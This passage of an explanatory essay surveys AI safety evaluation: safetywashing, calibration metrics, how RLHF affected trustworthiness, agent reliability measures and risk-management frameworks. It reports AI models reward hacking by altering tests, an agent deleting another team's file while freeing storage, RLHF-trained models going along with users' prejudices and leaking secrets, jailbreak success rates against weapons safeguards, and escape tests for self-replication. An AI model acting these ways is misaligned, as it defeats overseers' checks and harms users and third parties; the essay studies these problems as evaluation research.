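The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so by that standard TruthfulQA was as much a test of capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which developers can do unintentionally. For example, Google DeepMind has reported scores on a version of the bias test BBQ in which the text contains the answer. The test's designers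 included that version mainly to check reading comprehension, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%.

The choice of formula can create a correlation between measured calibration and accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). A model that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. The first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, because the score also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

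None of these correlations shows whether a higher benchmark score means less harm. TruthfulQA may measure something that protects people, since a model that repeats fewer medical myths presumably misleads fewer patients. Its high correlation with capability implies only that scores will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so a higher score isn't evidence of special effort on safety. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test that produced random scores would have one too.

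The WMDP result is almost inevitable, because the benchmark tests hazardous knowledge and models that know more in general also know more about this. It doesn't test whether a model would share the knowledge with a malicious user, or whether that person could do anything with it. But the result is evidence against treating trustworthiness as a single quantity that rises as risk falls, since scores for truthfulness and for potential misuse both tended to rise with capability in the same set of models. Ren and colleagues conclude that overall risk doesn't necessarily decrease when many safety scores improve.

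### What training on human preferences changed

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This comparison can help show what causes a property to change, which a correlation across models can't, because those models differ in size, data and training. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer they prefer. Many people expected this to make models more trustworthy in general.

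Li and colleagues trained four small open models on a public set of about 100,000 such comparisons, using two versions of the method. The table gives the average change.

| Property | Test | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognise that 983 described actions are wrong | 31% fewer misses |
| Toxicity | Complete sentences that invite offensive text | Negligible |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agrees with 1,152 biased statements | 150% more agreement |
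| Truthfulness | Choose the correct answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA | 25% less accurate |
| Privacy | Keep personal details secret after a user asks it to | 12% more leaks |

Li and colleagues suspect that, because people tend to prefer helpful answers, the training taught models to go along with users, including users who stated a prejudice or asked for a secret. Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from the first stage of training, in which the models imitated the preferred answers.

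The percentages make the effect on harm look clearer than it is. In the privacy test, the same conversation contains the secret and the request for it, so a leak matters only if somebody else gains access to that conversation. A model that agrees with a stereotype when asked might or might not treat job applicants equally. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading models, and the researchers used only one dataset. They expected larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any.

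Later work supports the general finding that properties don't improve together, but revises some details. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated than older ones but hardly more consistent. Training can also make several properties worse at once. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). A developer that improves one property therefore has to test the others again.

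### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, which can delete files or issue refunds as well as answer questions. They argue that an average success rate leaves out too much, such as whether failures are predictable. An agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks is easier to work with than one that fails at random 10% of the time, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

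They split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of results, they ran each task five times and calculated:

C = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the measure separates consistency from accuracy, so a buyer can't assume that an agent with a high score is accurate.

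Robustness is the share of an agent's usual success rate that it keeps when conditions change. An agent that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, as does one that drops from 40% to 36%. Rabanser and colleagues changed the wording of instructions, the format of data and the behaviour of software tools.

The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. In the earlier example, model A would score 0.91 and model B 0.76, although both are perfectly calibrated. This weakens the claim that the measures are independent of accuracy. But it probably strengthens the main finding, because rising accuracy should have raised the reliability scores, and they barely changed.

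That finding comes from tests of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, although the models became much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents usually coped well with broken tools, but many struggled when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions.

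Safety has its own formula:

S = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

A violation is a breach of a rule, such as changing a booking without authorisation, and its severity is scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The measure multiplies the likelihood of a violation by its severity, which is how engineers calculate risk, so the researchers have in effect included a risk estimate in a list of reliability measures.

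They keep this safety estimate out of the overall average because good consistency could otherwise hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. Yet their own formula would give that agent a safety score of 0.99. The formula is itself an average, and it caps severity at 1, so a catastrophe counts only four times as much as a minor breach. Their separate figures for the frequency and severity of violations are more informative, though still limited.

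Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Safety in this narrow sense therefore improved, while overall reliability barely did. The safety result is less certain than it looks, because another language model judged the violations and there were only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

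### How often agents cheat

Developers train AI models to score well on measurable targets. Rogero explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that these targets are mostly proxies for what people want. For example, passing a set of tests is a proxy for working code. A model may cheat by "reward hacking", which means scoring well on the proxy in an unintended way, such as by altering the tests. Greater ability doesn't necessarily prevent this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated even though they could recognise, when asked, that users wouldn't want them to.

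The AI security company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. For many models, it also gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
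|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Faisal gives cheating rates for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer has little reason to rely on a difference between 4% and 8%, but a difference between 1% and 60% is surely real.

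The models' ranking depends on which property is tested. The newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably choose a different model from a company whose agent works only on the company's own code. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest, but it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the results for every model.

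Cheating that only fools the scorer of a practice exercise harms nobody directly, but other cheating can do harm. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which would cost that team time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

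### "AI safety is not a model property"

In the 2024 essay "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked with Rabanser on the reliability study, argued that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing the context. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. Its text may be identical to that of an honest business email. The danger comes from the link and the sender's intention, and the model that writes the text may not have access to either.

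A model that refused to write anything a criminal could use would also refuse much ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email filters that can inspect links in a message. This is the same argument Leveson made about the gun in the desert and the gun in the mall.

How often a model cheats depends partly on the context. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that stricter instructions cut average cheating on a set of cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made some models cheat more.

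The argument is strongest for requests that are harmless in most contexts. It is weaker for detailed help with a nerve agent, which very few people legitimately need, so refusing does little harm. The differences between models in Gray Swan's tests also suggest that developers can make such help considerably harder to get. Someone who made 20 independent attempts to get past the biological safeguards would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% against Gemini 4 Neon. Both figures are uncomfortably high, and real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and companies can close their accounts. But safeguards still lower risk if some of the people they stop then give up.

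A second reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about people who misuse a model's output, whereas an agent can cause harm without a person acting on its output. When an agent deletes another team's file, for example, nobody has misused anything, and the agent's own tendencies are a direct cause. But the agent couldn't have deleted the file without permission to change it, so risk seems to depend on both the model and its surroundings. A model's cheating rate or break rate is therefore useful information about risk, but a company can't estimate the risk without also knowing what the agent can access and who is using it.

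Benchmarks can't establish how much model safeguards reduce actual harm. That would require knowing how many people try to misuse models, how many of them give up after a refusal, and how many find the same help elsewhere, such as from an open model.

### Harm factors and properties in one framework

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the AI RMF for developers of the largest models. Under the guide, developers should identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, because these models have no single intended use.

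The Berkeley profile keeps two lists. Under Measure 2, developers assess the trustworthiness characteristics, as in NIST's framework. Under Map 5.1, they consider factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm:

- correlated bias and discrimination
- damage to public trust or democratic processes
- correlated failures of robustness
- misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
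- the ability to manipulate or deceive people
- loss of understanding and control of a system

The word "correlated" shows why a second list is useful. Suppose a model slightly underrates applicants with foreign qualifications. Its fairness score is the same whether one employer uses it or a thousand do, but if a thousand use it, they may all reject the same people.

Barrett and colleagues' guide is long and demanding, and they acknowledge that some of its topics overlap. But it suits general-purpose models well because it assigns each task to the organisation with the best information or ability to do it. Before each major stage of development or deployment, the developer is supposed to compare the results with risk limits it set in advance.

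### Starting from dangerous capabilities

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), risk assessment starts with potential harms. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, developers describe scenarios in which the harm could happen, test the model, and compare the results with risk tiers they defined beforehand, based at least partly on the model's capabilities.

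Trustworthiness properties have a smaller role in the code. It lists unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and a tendency to make up facts among the possible causes to investigate for one of these risks. NIST's generative AI profile similarly attaches properties to risks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. For example, if a model could substantially help a person with little training to make a biological weapon, the company must have strong protections before releasing it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies this kind of approach to several models. To assess self-replication, it puts models in scenarios where they could escape and looks for dangerous behaviour, such as acquiring more resources or acting to survive.

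A capability threshold is a rough judgement of inherent risk. As in functional safety, the more dangerous a model's abilities, the better its safeguards have to be. This requires two kinds of test, and OpenAI distinguishes evaluations of whether a model has a capability from evaluations of how well its safeguards hold up. The worrying combination is high capability with weak safeguards, which a single trustworthiness score might hide if it counted capability as a strength.

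Capability thresholds suit rare disasters, where nobody can wait for outcome data, but they do less about ordinary harm. A model that gives slightly worse advice to people who write in poor English might never reach a threshold, however many people it affects. The EU partly covers this gap by regulating uses separately, so a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model must still meet the rules for high-risk systems. A company outside the EU that relied only on capability thresholds would lack this second check. The Berkeley profile is more likely to catch this kind of harm, but it requires more work and some duplication.

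Raza and colleagues propose a third design, which includes risk in the list of properties. Their framework has eight dimensions of trustworthiness, and "safety" includes misuse and dangerous capabilities. They report a profile of eight scores from 0 to 4 and advise against averaging them by default. They also add vetoes. For instance, an agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets a safety score of zero, whatever its other safety results.

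The vetoes prevent a good score from hiding a very bad one, but the thresholds are the same for every use. An agent that acts unsafely in 19% of cases does not trigger the veto. That rate might be tolerable in an agent that sorts holiday photos but would be alarming in one that manages a hospital's drug orders. Raza and colleagues evaluate the whole system, including its tools and guardrails, and allow evaluators to add tests for particular uses. The hospital would still have to decide how many unsafe actions it could accept.
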